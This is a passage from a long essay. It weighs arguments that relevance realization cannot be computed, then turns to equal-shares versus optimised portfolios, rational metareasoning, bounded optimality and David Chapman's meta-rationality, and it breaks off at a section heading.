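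Roli and colleagues argue that algorithms "operate deductively" and so can't go beyond their premises. Every step of a program does follow from its instructions and inputs. But a program given reports of a thousand black ravens can follow an instruction to predict that the next raven will be black. That prediction is an inductive guess that doesn't follow from the reports. Roli and colleagues answer that the program needs the categories "raven" and "black" before it can make the guess. This is a better objection, and whether it succeeds depends on whether programs can form categories of their own.

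The strongest defence of step 1 is that possible uses don't form a set, because new goals keep creating new ones. In that case there may be no precisely defined function for a computer to compute. But a proof that something is uncomputable also needs a precisely defined function. For example, when Turing proved that no program can decide which programs stop, he had exact definitions of a program and of stopping. Jaeger and colleagues come close to accepting this when they say it no longer makes sense to ask whether organisms are computable if nobody can completely formalize them. But then they can't use the theory of computability to show that a machine must fail where an organism succeeds.

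### Where the regress stops

Picking out relevant features cannot always require another search, because then a bacterium would never get started. It can respond to sugar without first searching for a reason to. A bacterium swims in a fairly straight line, tumbles, and sets off in a new direction, and it tumbles less often when the sugar around it is increasing. Suppose it moves along a line at 20 micrometres per second, swimming for four seconds at a time when the sugar is increasing and for one second when it is decreasing. One run in each direction takes five seconds and brings it 60 micrometres closer to the sugar. Jaeger and colleagues attribute this habit to trial and error over countless generations.

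A machine could stop the regress in the same way. A robot with a sugar sensor can follow the bacterium's rule with a few lines of code, without a further search to decide that sugar matters. Its designer decided that, whereas the bacterium's rule came from natural selection. But step 4 concerns how an agent can avoid an endless series of searches, and both the robot and the bacterium avoid it. The example is awkward for Jaeger and colleagues because they insist that a bacterium adjusting its tumbling realizes relevance just as much as a person weighing her options does.

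Their best answer is that the robot copies one product of relevance realization without the process that produced it. The bacterium's descendants may come to use new foods and avoid new poisons, while the robot will follow the same rule until someone changes it. This distinguishes a bacterium from a fixed program, but training or simulated evolution can also change a program's rules. The question is then whether such a process can keep producing anything new.

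Roli and colleagues argue that deciding what is relevant cannot be computed, and cite artificial life simulations as evidence. In one, called Avida, digital creatures compete to survive and reproduce, and some have evolved into parasites. But such simulations tend to get stuck at a certain level of complexity. Roli and colleagues think this is because the programmers determine at the start what can count as food. That may be the reason, but another possible explanation is that natural evolution has had far more time and a far larger world. The failure of the simulations so far doesn't show which explanation is right.

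Researchers continue to look for simple forms of agency inside computed worlds. *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search* (2025) looks for them in grids of cells like the Game of Life. It acknowledges that the grid, the possible states of the cells and the scale of the rules are all fixed in advance, whereas real-world processes interact at many scales.

Vervaeke, who co-wrote the 2024 argument, had earlier helped develop a theory of relevance that doesn't require step 6. He and two colleagues proposed in 2012 that an agent plays opposing strategies against each other, such as exploring new options and exploiting what it already knows, and shifts its effort towards whatever is working. Relevance emerges from this competition, so no master search has to identify it first. Jaeger and colleagues use this idea, which they call opponent processing, but they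 say the earlier theory still treats it as an iterative algorithm. They object that the theory takes the agent's goals for granted. That may be a good reason to want a further theory of goals, but their own source still contains a computational way to avoid the regress.

### What Gödel's theorem supports

Jaeger and colleagues call their case an "incompleteness argument" and compare it to Gödel's theorem. According to the modern form of the theorem, any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a computer can check, leaves some true statements about numbers unproved. They ask why we should expect to formalize the large world we live in if we can't completely formalize mathematics.

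This analogy leaves out the step that makes Gödel's theorem a proof, which is constructing, for any such system, a particular statement that the system can't prove. Jaeger and colleagues have no way to construct, for any given program, a problem of relevance that the program must fail but an organism can solve. One can design situations to defeat a particular program, like the road whose builders read Emmy's map and then build something else, but these defeat organisms too.

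Roli and colleagues also rely on the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who described an organism by a diagram in which the organism's own components produce every component that does any work. According to Roli and colleagues, Rosen proved that this kind of organization "has no largest model". In 2009, Matteo Mossio and two colleagues showed that a recursive program can express Rosen's diagram. Roli and colleagues accept this result but reply that Rosen denied only that one model could capture everything an organism does, not that computers can model some or even most of it.

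Every formal model leaves out some behaviour, but Roli and colleagues also concede that the model can always be extended to include it. In the same way, every whole number has a larger one, so there is no largest. To show that general intelligence is impossible for machines, they would need to find a behaviour that no model can include or prove that no program can extend the models.

Gödel's theorem doesn't supply either. A program can add the statement that Gödel's method constructs to the system as a new axiom, then repeat the process on the enlarged system. It will never reach a system that proves every truth of arithmetic, but nobody has shown that people can do that either. The comparison does support the more modest conclusion that an agent should expect to keep revising its model and never finish.

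### What counts as a predefined ontology

Whether a program can extend its frame itself depends partly on what step 5 means by a frame that someone has given it. Roli and colleagues call this frame an ontology, meaning the objects, properties and relations that a program can represent. To the objection that deep learning detects patterns no programmer described, they reply that a system's designers still choose the variables, the training conditions and the measure of success, so the ontology is implicit in those choices.

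In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) extends this answer to large language models. He counts every correlation a model extracts as part of its "digital ontology", even those no human could detect, because they were already in the data. The model's designers also set its task, such as completing phrases.

In a narrow sense, a predefined ontology is a description of objects and their properties that somebody wrote down. Toast has one, with its five states of an egg. A neural network that learns from photographs doesn't need one. Its designers specify the pixels, but this doesn't fix the categories, because the network can learn to respond to edges, wheels or faces. A million pixels with 256 levels of brightness each allow 256^1,000,000 different images, some of which show objects that nobody has invented yet.

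Jaeger uses "ontology" in a much wider sense, which includes whatever a system can extract from its data. In this sense no program goes beyond its ontology, but this follows from the definition and tells us little about what the program can do. By the same standard, people might not go beyond theirs either. The light-sensitive cells in a person's eye limit what she can receive, and evolution and experience shape how she interprets it. A mathematician's new theorem would not count as new, since it follows from the axioms.

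Roli and colleagues reply that mathematicians don't find theorems by deduction. They cite Andrew Wiles, who compared his work on Fermat's last theorem to stumbling around in a series of dark rooms, finding the light switch in one before going on to the next. The comparison convincingly describes how discovery feels, but it doesn't establish that a computer couldn't carry out the process behind a flash of insight.

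Their point about the measure of success is stronger. A learning system needs some standard for which patterns to keep, because large datasets contain many accidental ones. Jaeger and colleagues raise the same difficulty for predictive processing, a theory in which the brain gives more weight to signals that it can learn to predict. The theory assumes that the brain already monitors certain channels and, in its Bayesian form, already has prior probabilities, but it doesn't explain how a limited creature in a large world came to have them. Evolution could plausibly have supplied them to the brain, and design and training could do the same for a machine. The argument shows that learning can't start from nothing, but not that it has to start from a living body.

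### Computationalist replies

Defenders of computationalism, the view that thinking is a kind of computation, have a general reason to doubt the impossibility claim. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025) distinguishes two theses. The Church–Turing thesis says that a Turing machine can compute every function that a person could calculate by following a definite method. The physical version says that a Turing machine can efficiently simulate any physically possible process. If the physical version is true, a computer could simulate a person, including whatever she does when she decides what is relevant.

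Jaeger and colleagues agree that organisms obey the laws of physics, but they reject the physical thesis and offer organisms as the counterexample. They could be right, since the thesis is unproven. However, their main reason for this is their claim that no algorithm can fully capture relevance realization or the self-making organization behind it. The counterexample is therefore no stronger than the arguments in the last few sections.

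A simpler argument assumes that an organism's senses and movements have limited precision and that it lives for a limited time. It then has a finite number of possible sensory histories, and a table could specify its response to each one. The table would be far too large to write, but a computer could in principle follow it. Jaeger and colleagues can reject the assumption of limited precision, because they think physical processes are generally not discrete. If the assumption holds, however, nothing an organism observably does is uncomputable in the strict sense, and the difficulty is finding a practical program that does as well.

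Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, makes a similar distinction in reply to Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue that nobody can perfectly model or emulate the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport objects that they show only that this is impossible in practice, with current mathematical techniques, and don't rule out other kinds of theory. Roli and colleagues also limit their conclusion, saying that general intelligence is impossible in the "current algorithmic frame" of AI research. But this frame includes everything a Turing machine can do, so their claim covers much more than current techniques. Jaeger's conclusion in 2023 was milder, at least in his summary, where he calls true general intelligence in this framework "extremely unlikely".

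Another response is to formalize relevance realization directly. *Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024), later revised to include new theorems, presents a mathematical model of embodied agents that it says does this. Jaeger and colleagues could accept such a model as a partial description, since they deny only that a formal model can be complete. Their view is therefore difficult to test, because a failed model counts in its favour and a successful one may still have left something out.

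They could also distinguish what a system does from how it does it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out that two programs can sort the same list by different methods, so the same results can come from different processes. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) similarly argues that a machine could match human conversation without the physical process that consciousness requires. Relevance realization might likewise be a biological process that computers can imitate but not carry out. Step 6 would then be true of organisms, but it would remain open whether a computer could select the relevant features just as well.

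Roli and colleagues grant that if nobody could tell a sophisticated imitation from real agency, their argument might have no practical importance. They answer that their theory explains more than the alternative, since it also accounts for how organisms maintain and repair themselves. This is a reason to use the theory in biology, but it doesn't identify a task at which the imitation would fail.

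The imitation would still have no stake in the result. Jaeger and colleagues argue that if nothing is good or bad for you, then nothing is relevant to you. This is plausible, but a system may be able to work out what is relevant to someone else. An architect can notice that a staircase is too steep for her client's elderly mother, even though the architect will never live in the house. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that she understands this only because she has a body and cares about things. Their argument mainly addresses whether a program has goals of its own, which is a separate question from whether it could notice the problem with the staircase without caring.

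Critics also object to making life a condition of agency from the start. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?*, a 2018 paper, objects that equating mind with life rules out artificial cognition simply because machines lack the right biology. Gangopadhyay, Knappik and Puusepp (2025), in *Varieties of agency*, report a related warning from the philosopher Wong that we need to consider both a system's organization and its behaviour to decide whether it is an agent. Jaeger and colleagues argue for the importance of biology, so they aren't just assuming their conclusion. But most of their argument concerns organization, and they say little about what behaviour would count against their view.

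Some researchers treat the contrast with organisms as guidance for building machines. *Shared worlds, shared minds* (2025) says that living creatures learn by acting while they keep themselves alive, whereas current generative AI learns its models passively. It looks for ways to develop AI that is physically and socially embedded in the world. Roli and colleagues are open to robots made from living cells, which they don't regard as algorithmic. They add that a machine able to choose its own goals would not share ours and might be beyond our control.

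## Choosing a decision method by rule: investing and metareasoning

A program might choose well among methods that somebody has already written down, even if no program can work out from scratch what is relevant. For example, an investor dividing her savings among several funds can estimate each fund's average return, how much its returns fluctuate and how closely the funds move together, then calculate the best mix with a formula that economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. Or she can put the same amount into every fund.

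### Equal shares against the calculated optimum

Markowitz's investor wants a high average return with little risk, so she picks the mix with the highest value of

average return − (γ/2) · variance

where the variance measures how much the mix fluctuates and γ is how much she dislikes fluctuation. If her estimates are exactly right, no other mix scores higher. DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, tested what happens when the estimates come from past returns. They compared equal shares with 14 models of optimal portfolio choice on seven sets of monthly data, including sectors of the US stock market, industries and national stock markets.

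*1/N*, a 2006 draft of the study, describes the procedure. For each month, DeMiguel and colleagues estimated what a model needed from the previous 120 months, calculated the mix and recorded what it earned in the month that followed. One of their measures was the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those returns. Some of the monthly ratios for Markowitz's formula were:

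| Data | Formula, with the whole record known in advance | Formula, with estimates from the past 120 months | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the S&P 500 | 0.385 | 0.079 | 0.188 |
| National stock markets | 0.209 | −0.072 | 0.128 |
| US shares grouped by size and book value | 0.536 | −0.003 | 0.175 |

An investor who knew the true averages would have done far better with the formula than with equal shares, but one who had to estimate them would have done worse with the formula in every data set.

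Economists had designed many of the other models to cope with poor estimates. A Bayesian version pulls each fund's estimated return partway towards a common value. It beat equal shares in only one of the six data sets that the draft reports in full, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Another approach uses a range of probabilities and picks the mix that does best in the worst case, much as an infra-Bayesian agent does. DeMiguel and colleagues did not report it separately because its results must lie between those of two other models that had both done poorly. One of the better models ignored estimated returns and chose the mix with the least risk, without allowing bets against any fund. It had a higher Sharpe ratio than equal shares in four of the six data sets, but the difference was statistically significant in only one.

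None of the 14 models was consistently better than equal shares. Many of the differences were too small to tell apart from luck, so this doesn't show that equal shares is the best rule. DeMiguel and colleagues say they use it as a benchmark that a more sophisticated method should be able to beat, not as a recommendation.

### How a small error becomes a large bet

A calculation in the draft shows how the formula goes wrong. Suppose two funds both return 8% a year on average with a standard deviation of 20%, and move almost exactly together, with a correlation of 0.99. The best mix is half of each. But suppose the investor estimates the first fund's return at 9%. For two funds with equal risk, the share of her savings that the formula puts in the first one is

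w₁ = (µ₁ − ρµ₂) / [(1 − ρ)(µ₁ + µ₂)]

where µ₁ and µ₂ are the estimated returns and ρ is the correlation. This gives (9 − 7.92) / (0.01 × 17) = 6.35. She should therefore put 635% of her savings in the first fund and −535% in the second, which means borrowing shares of the second fund and selling them to buy more of the first. Since both funds really return 8%, she still earns 8% on average, but the standard deviation rises from 20% to about 26%. She has taken on more risk and gets nothing for it.

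More data would make the estimates better. DeMiguel and colleagues worked out how much an investor needs before the formula can be expected to beat equal shares. In the simplest case, she knows the risks and correlations and has to estimate only the average returns. If there are N funds and she has M months of data, she should use the formula only if

M > N / (S*² − S²)

where S* is the Sharpe ratio of the truly best mix and S is that of equal shares. With 25 funds and monthly ratios of, say, 0.15 and 0.12, she needs 25 / 0.0081, or about 3,090 months. For parameters that match the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues give a figure of around 3,000 months for 25 funds and 6,000 for 50, when the investor has to estimate the risks as well. That is 250 and 500 years. In practice, investors use five or ten years.

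The inequality also implies that the formula should beat equal shares when the record is long, there are few funds and the best mix is much better than equal shares.

### Better forecasts

*In Defense of Optimization* (Kritzman, Page and Turkington, 2010) attributes the problem to the forecasts rather than the formula. Averages over a short recent period often give implausible expectations. Ten years that end in a crash, for example, can make stocks look worse than cash, and few investors would expect that to continue. Kritzman and colleagues found that optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares if the investor takes expected returns from a longer record, or even just makes up plausible ones. In a 2025 summary, Kritzman and colleagues add that anyone who prefers equal shares in principle must believe that all information about returns, risks and correlations is worthless.

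That is a fair reply to anyone who concludes from the 2009 study that optimising is pointless. It is also compatible with most of the study's findings, since DeMiguel and colleagues also attribute the problem mainly to errors in estimating average returns and call for better estimates. But the reply depends heavily on the expected returns being "plausible". Markowitz's formula gives an answer for any set of expected returns, so the investor has to reject the implausible ones before she uses it.

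Later work supports the view that the better method depends on the investor and the task. *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (Allen, Lizieri and Satchell, 2019) finds that investors with even modest forecasting ability gain substantially from optimising, and gain more when they consider more assets. For investors who rely on past averages, having more assets makes optimising less attractive. *Horses for Courses* (Platanakis, Sutcliffe and Ye, 2020) favours optimisation for dividing money among broad asset classes and equal shares for dividing it among stocks within a class.

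### Bias and variance

A rule that makes no use of the data can predict better than one that does because there are two ways for an estimate to be wrong. It can be off target on average, which statisticians call bias, or it can vary with the particular data the estimator happened to get, which is variance. For the average squared error of an estimate, the two add up:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a fund's true average return is 10% a year, with a standard deviation of 20%. An investor who estimates it by averaging the last ten years of returns has an unbiased estimate, but her expected squared error is 20²/10 = 40. Another investor assumes that every fund returns 8%. His estimate is always 2 points too low, so his squared error is 4, a tenth of hers. She needs more than 100 years of data to do better than he does. But if the fund's true return were 16%, his squared error would be 64,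 and her ten-year average would be the better estimate.

In 2009, the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton used this trade-off to defend the simple rules, or heuristics, that people use in everyday judgements. One such rule is take-the-best. To guess which of two cities is larger, you check clues in order of reliability and stop at the first one that distinguishes them. If the first clue is whether a city is a capital, and only one of them is, you choose that one. The rule is biased because it ignores most of what you know, but it requires few estimates, so there is less room for error in them. Gigerenzer and Brighton argued that such a rule can be more accurate as well as easier to use, whereas psychologists had often explained these rules as giving up accuracy to save effort.

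Gigerenzer holds that a rule is rational only relative to an environment, if it exploits how things are arranged there. He calls this ecological rationality, and thinks of the mind as having an adaptive toolbox, a collection of rules that each work in some environments and fail in others. For instance, dividing money equally among the options works well for 50 similar funds with ten years of data, but poorly for three very different assets with a long record.

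This is a strong argument against judging people only by whether they obey the laws of probability. But it makes the rationality of a choice depend on having picked the right strategy. An investor with three funds and 40 years of data can't learn from the equal-shares rule whether to use it. Lieder and Griffiths, in *When to use which heuristic*, start from the question of how people decide which strategy to use.

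### What a calculation is worth

Rational metareasoning means choosing what to compute, or which method to use, by weighing the expected benefit of thinking against the time and other resources it uses. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a standard of this kind, "type II rationality", which he defined as maximising expected utility while taking into account the resources used in deliberation. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea for AI around 1990.

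Suppose someone has a plan worth 10. A rival plan is equally likely to be worth 12 or 6, so on average it is worth 9, and without further thought she should keep the plan she has. If she can find out what the rival is worth, she will switch if it is 12 and stay with 10 if it is 6:

0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 11

Finding out therefore gains her 1 on average. If the time and effort take away 0.4, she still comes out 0.6 ahead and should find out. If they take away more than 1, she should just act. As with the boat survey, finding out is worth something only because it could change her choice.

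Most thinking is less reliable than this. Suppose her analysis of the rival gives the right answer 80% of the time. If the result is 12, the rival is worth 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 6 = 10.8 on average. Before the analysis, she therefore expects 0.5 × 10.8 + 0.5 × 10 = 10.4, a gain of 0.4 that just covers the cost.

She can also go wrong by valuing each step of her thinking separately. Suppose a different rival is worth 13 if two independent conditions both hold, and 6 otherwise. Each condition has a probability of 1/2, and checking one reduces her payoff by 0.2. If she checks one condition and it holds, the rival is worth 9.5 on average. That is less than the 10 she expects from her current plan, so this check alone wouldn't change her choice and has no value. But if she checks the second condition whenever the first holds, she finds a plan worth 13 a quarter of the time. On average, this adds 0.75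 to her payoff, and the checks subtract 0.3. An agent who looks only one step ahead would never make the first check. To avoid this mistake, it has to compare whole sequences of computations, and there may be a huge number of them. Russell and Subramanian point out that deciding what to compute is often harder than solving the original problem.

### Learning which strategy to use

Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning*, apply the same idea to the toolbox. They define the value of using a strategy s on a problem as

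VOC(s, problem) = E[U(action that s selects) − c · T(s, problem)]

where VOC stands for "value of computation", U is the utility of the action, T is how long the strategy takes and c is what each unit of time is worth.

Suppose our investor's forecasts are good enough that optimising would earn her £130 a year on her savings, compared with £100 from equal shares. Splitting the money equally takes her five minutes and optimising takes three hours. If her time is worth £24 an hour, equal shares is worth 100 − 2 = £98 after subtracting the value of her time, and optimising is worth 130 − 72 = £58. With ten times as much money, equal shares would be worth £998 and optimising £1,228. The amount of money is a feature of the problem that she can see before she chooses a method, so she can use it to make the choice.

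She can't calculate these values by running both methods first, since that would take longer than using the more accurate one. Lieder and Griffiths propose that people learn to predict them. After using a method, a person remembers the problem's features, the method, how well it worked and how long it took. She uses these memories to predict how accurate and how fast each method is likely to be on a new problem with similar features. She also has to try methods that look worse, since otherwise she might never discover that one of them is better.

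Some earlier theories say that people learn which strategy works best on average in an environment. Sorting a list shows why this can fall short. One method inserts each item in turn into its place among those already sorted. With 16 items, this takes 15 comparisons if the list is already in order and 120 if it is in reverse order. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then merges them, takes between 32 and 49 comparisons whatever the order. Someone who always uses the method that is better on average will use the wrong one for many lists, but could pick the right one each time by looking at how nearly sorted the list is.

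Lieder, Plunkett and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithm selection by rational metareasoning as a model of human strategy selection*, found that a method based on metareasoning chose sorting algorithms better than existing methods did. Lieder and Griffiths later reported four new experiments with people, the first on sorting. They found that after limited experience, people could choose the sorting strategy that worked best for each problem. Their model could explain this result, but the older theories could not. They also used the model to simulate earlier findings about decisions and mental arithmetic.

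In one of the studies they simulated, from 2006, Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto asked people to choose repeatedly between investments described by several attributes. When a single attribute determined which investment was better, people learned within minutes to rely on that attribute alone; otherwise, they learned to combine several. In another study, from 1988, John Payne and colleagues found that people switch to faster rules under time pressure, and concentrate on the most likely outcomes when the others are much less likely.

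These results are good evidence that people choose strategies more sensibly than their mistakes would suggest. They don't show that the choices are optimal, and Lieder and Griffiths claim only that people gradually make more rational use of fallible rules. The participants also learned from one fairly stable kind of problem. Lieder and Griffiths's theory describes an environment by how often each kind of problem occurs, and a person who buys one house in her life has no such record to learn from.

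### Thinking about how much to think

The investor who decides whether to spend three hours optimising has already spent some time on that decision. If she should compare the benefits and drawbacks of thinking, perhaps she should also have compared the benefits and drawbacks of making that comparison, and so on. Savage feared this regress when he considered treating calculation as an act.

There are two difficulties here, which don't always occur together. The first is that reflection can use up the gain from choosing better. In the first example above, checking the rival plan left a net gain of 0.6. If each further level of reflection reduces that gain by 0.1, six levels use it up. But if each level reduces it by only a tenth as much as the level below, all the further levels together reduce it by 0.04 + 0.004 + …, which is less than 0.05. The second difficulty is that an agent who must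 justify every calculation by a prior one can never begin, however little effort each calculation takes.

In Lieder and Griffiths's model, people avoid most of the computation by consulting a quick learned prediction of each strategy's value instead of working it out. This also gives the agent a starting point, because she doesn't have to justify the learning mechanism each time she uses it. There is still the question of whether it is the right mechanism, to which Russell and Subramanian offer an answer.

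### Judging the program

Russell and Subramanian object to Good's standard because it requires the best deliberation for each decision but ignores the computation needed to find that deliberation. Under their own standard, bounded optimality, the designer scores whole programs and looks for the best one a given machine can run. A program that spends too long deciding how to think scores lower, as it would for any other delay, so the designer doesn't need a separate standard for each level of reasoning.

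Their example is a machine that reads the postcodes on letters and sorts them into bins. The machine must act on its best reading of each letter when the next one arrives, which happens at an unpredictable moment. Suppose, to simplify, that the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any time within ten seconds. A quick reader takes 2 seconds and is right 40% of the time, and a slow one takes 6 seconds and is right 90% of the time. A letter that neither has finished reading scores nothing.

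| Program | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Quick reader only | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| Slow reader only | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |
| Quick reader, then slow reader | 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42 |

The machine should run both readers in order. It never checks whether it has time for the slow reader, because the designer has already settled that question for all letters. If the designer knew exactly when the next letter would come, the best program would be the single most accurate reader that finishes in time. In a simulation with 40 readers of different speeds and six letters arriving per minute, Russell and Subramanian found that the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single reader on the same computer.

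They also prove that a designer who doesn't know how much time the machine will have can make up for this with a computer four times as fast, as long as some signal tells the program when time is up. The program first runs the best method for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. Suppose the deadline turns out to be 5 seconds. The methods for 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds would take 15 seconds altogether on the original computer, but the faster one finishes them in 3.75. It then has the result of the eight-second method, which is at least as good as that of any five-second method. A completely formal rule can therefore handle this missing input, and the designer knows how much extra speed it requires.

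Finding the best program is hard. Russell and Subramanian consider a computer with 8 megabytes of memory that plays chess. The number of possible programs for it has about 20 million digits, and they do not identify the best one. The designer must therefore also decide how long to search. This hardly matters for the mail sorter, because a machine that handles six letters a minute sorts about three million a year, and even a small improvement can justify a lot of work. But this argument depends on the program being used many times. If an agent faces a single decision in a single situation, as the sailor does with her boat, finding the best program is no easier than finding the best deliberation, and Russell and Subramanian note that the two standards then coincide.

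### Taking one's chances

Loui's agent, which acts on its best argument when time runs out, avoids the regress by giving up on optimality at the top level. Loui writes that at some level "one has to take one's chances." He also doubts that "optimal" means much for an analysis that could go on forever, since the agent may revise its model a moment later.

Loui illustrates this with an imaginary phone call from San Francisco airport, in which he asks the decision theorist Howard Raiffa whether to rent an Alfa Romeo. Raiffa asks him for all the relevant distinctions, events and courses of action. When Loui protests that he has no time, Raiffa tells him to keep to the important ones, and Loui asks how important. Raiffa could reply that they should model the expected utility of leaving out various considerations, or that they should start with what comes to mind and refine it later. Loui thinks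 Bayesians want only the first reply to count as legitimate, though the second is the one that makes sense.

This seems right for someone standing in an airport. Russell and Subramanian's standard isn't much help there, and a person who waits for a justified stopping rule will miss the last car. But an agent that merely takes its chances may choose badly. Loui leaves it to programmers to install a good search strategy beforehand, so he relies on a designer too.

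The equal-shares result is also a problem for his idea that a fuller argument defeats a simpler one. By this rule, an argument from estimated returns, risks and correlations should defeat the argument for splitting the money equally, yet an investor with ten years of data usually does worse by following the fuller argument. He can respond to this because he also allows arguments about arguments. For example, when two acts differ little in value, he counts the robustness of one as a reason to choose it. But the investor can use this reason only if she knows that her estimates are fragile, and they look just as exact whether they rest on ten years of data or on 300.

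### The list of methods and the score

All of these proposals need a list of methods and a way to score them. For Lieder and Griffiths, the list is the strategies a person already has, and she learns which of them suit which features of a problem. Their theory doesn't explain how she invents new ones. Bounded optimality seems to do better, because its list contains every program the machine can run, including ones nobody has thought of. That list is complete, unlike the conservationist's or the cook's list of states, but nobody can search all of it. In the mail sorter example, Russell and Subramanian start from a given set of readers, each with a known speed and accuracy.

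Russell and Subramanian do show how a designer can obtain some of this from experience. If a learning algorithm finds readers that are within 0.02 of the best of their kind, and estimates their accuracy to within 0.01, the resulting program will be within 0.04 of the optimum. The algorithm learns from past letters and the machine's score on each, but it does not learn what deserves a high score. They describe the utility function as external to both the agent and its environment, and as defining the designer's problem.

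Their mail sorter has four possible outcomes: the right bin, the wrong bin, the reject bin and a jam. Suppose an envelope is leaking white powder but has a clear postcode. The best possible program for this machine sends it to the right bin and gets the maximum score. The program has no reason to use the reject bin, which is there so that a clerk can later look at letters the machine can't read. A designer who thought of powder could add a sensor and a fifth outcome, and the same mathematics would then find the best program for the new machine.

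Equal shares, the simplest method, also depends on a list, because the investor has to know N, the number of funds. She puts 80% of her money in shares if her employer offers four share funds and one bond fund, but only 40% if it offers two share funds and three bond funds, though nothing about her or the markets has changed.

She may also have a credit card debt on which she pays 20% interest. Paying it off would probably do her more good than either method of investing, but it isn't one of the funds, so neither equal shares nor Markowitz's formula can include it. A metareasoner that has learned to choose between the two will pick the better one for her amount of money and years of data, without considering the debt. Somebody has to notice that the problem was set up wrongly, which is the kind of judgement David Chapman thinks no formula can supply. A financial adviser might instead add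 debts to the standard form for new clients, and then the formula would cover them too.

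## Chapman's meta-rationality and the defence of formal ideals

David Chapman, who had studied planning programs at MIT, uses the term "meta-rationality" for judging, choosing, adapting and creating rational methods in light of a particular situation. He introduces it in *In the Cells of the Eggplant*, a book he publishes on his website, Meaningness. The title comes from an exchange in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and a friend says yes, but then explains that it is in the cells of the eggplant when the first person can't see any.

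The friend's answer is true, since an eggplant is mostly water, but it doesn't help someone who is thirsty. In *Rationalism's responses to trouble*, a chapter of the book, Chapman moves the refrigerator to a biology laboratory. An eggplant gives off a little water vapour, which could ruin a sample that a researcher has to keep dry. If she asks whether there is water in the refrigerator, "yes" is the right answer. The contents are the same in both cases, so the right answer also depends on why someone asks.

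A more precise question, such as whether there is a container of fairly pure water that someone could easily drink, still leaves it unclear whether a tray of ice counts. It does for someone who can wait an hour, but not for someone who has to swallow a pill now. Chapman calls such considerations "unenumerable", because nobody could take account of every factor that might matter in some situation.

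Chapman concludes that we should judge categories by how well they serve a purpose, since most of them can't be true or false. His example is an encyclopedia imagined by Jorge Luis Borges, which divides animals into categories such as those that belong to the Emperor, stray dogs, and those that have just broken a flower vase. The classification is bad for any purpose, but it isn't false. Chapman calls this indefiniteness nebulosity and thinks it belongs to the world as well as to our language or knowledge. A rotting eggplant gradually stops being an eggplant, and neither a better dictionary nor a closer look would reveal the exact moment. But he doesn't think categories are a matter of opinion, because an eggplant won't quench anyone's thirst, whatever they believe about it.

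The example supports the missing-input claim, because somebody has to choose the categories before anyone can apply logic or probability. It doesn't show that formal methods fail once the categories are chosen. In the laboratory, the researcher can replace "water" with a humidity limit that an instrument can check.

### Judgement about methods

Chapman uses "rationality" for systematic, formal methods, which range from mathematical logic to a chemistry manual or, at the weakest, a checklist. These methods deal with classes of things. In *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, he imagines a company that lets Bertrand submit his timesheets late because he is on an expedition to the South Pole. The policy is rational in this sense if it makes an exception for anybody out of internet range, but not if it makes one just for Bertrand.

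Chapman thinks people should use formal methods often. He rejects what he calls rationalism, meaning any belief system that exaggerates the power of these methods, usually by treating them as guaranteed to be correct or optimal. The mildest belief he counts as rationalism is that formal rationality is all anyone needs to think and act well. Stronger versions include the belief that there is a fixed criterion of rationality, or one master method that guarantees the best result. Chapman objects that a proof about a formal system doesn't establish how the system relates to real things such as clouds and eggplants. By his definition, some of the best-known defenders of formal methods aren't clearly rationalists. Savage, for instance, admitted that he had no rule for choosing a small world.

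Meta-rationality is the informal reasoning that connects methods with situations. It includes finding and stating problems, and evaluating, choosing, combining, modifying and creating methods for solving them. In *Making meta-rationality available*, Chapman describes a new programmer who loses patience while her colleagues argue about what a "product" really is. She thinks it is just a database object that they could code in ten lines. But suppose the software is for a supermarket. If each record stands for a kind of vegetable, the software can keep count of the eggplants but can't record that a particular one has gone rotten. The team is choosing what its program will be able to represent, and a bad choice would take a lot of work to correct later.

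In another of Chapman's invented examples, a data science graduate student is helping ecologists analyse how species prey on one another. The student rushes to an advisor with a clever algorithm that avoids comparing every pair of species. The advisor asks what it is for. The algorithm isn't original enough to publish easily, and the student wants to graduate this year, so its cleverness has no value in itself. The student answers that comparing all the pairs is hopeless because the work grows with the square of the number of species.

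The advisor then asks how many species there are. There are about a thousand, which makes a million pairs. Each pair needs between a hundred and a thousand arithmetic operations, so the whole calculation takes at most about a billion. The student guesses that a computer would need a minute, or a few hours at worst, and realises that the algorithm has taken a week to develop. The student protests that the simple approach would fail with a million species. That may be true, since a million times as many pairs would turn a minute into almost two years, but the ecologists have only about a thousand species.

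If the student had listed both methods and estimated how long each would take, the formulas of rational metareasoning would have led to the same advice. But the student never listed the simple method, because of a general belief that such algorithms are no good. The advisor's question about purpose brought it back into consideration. But a formal rule could also have helped. If the department's handbook had required students to estimate how long the obvious method would take before inventing another, the student would have saved the week.

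Chapman (2024) says in *Meta-rational practices* that no technical manual for meta-rationality can exist. He instead offers a general question, "What does the situation need?", and some maxims. One maxim is that model builders tend to leave out whatever is too nebulous to fit, and that this omission usually causes trouble later. In his example, a tidy model of an epidemic ignores growing religious opposition to the countermeasures. Nobody can predict numerically how strong the opposition will be, so the model can't produce the forecasts its builders wanted, though they might still be able to turn it into a qualitative guide to what to do.

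By mid-2020, Chapman had completed only the first two of the book's five Parts, on the failures of rationalism and on everyday reasonableness. He has since published drafts of later chapters, including some from Part Four, the practical guide to meta-rationality.

### The shortest path through a maze

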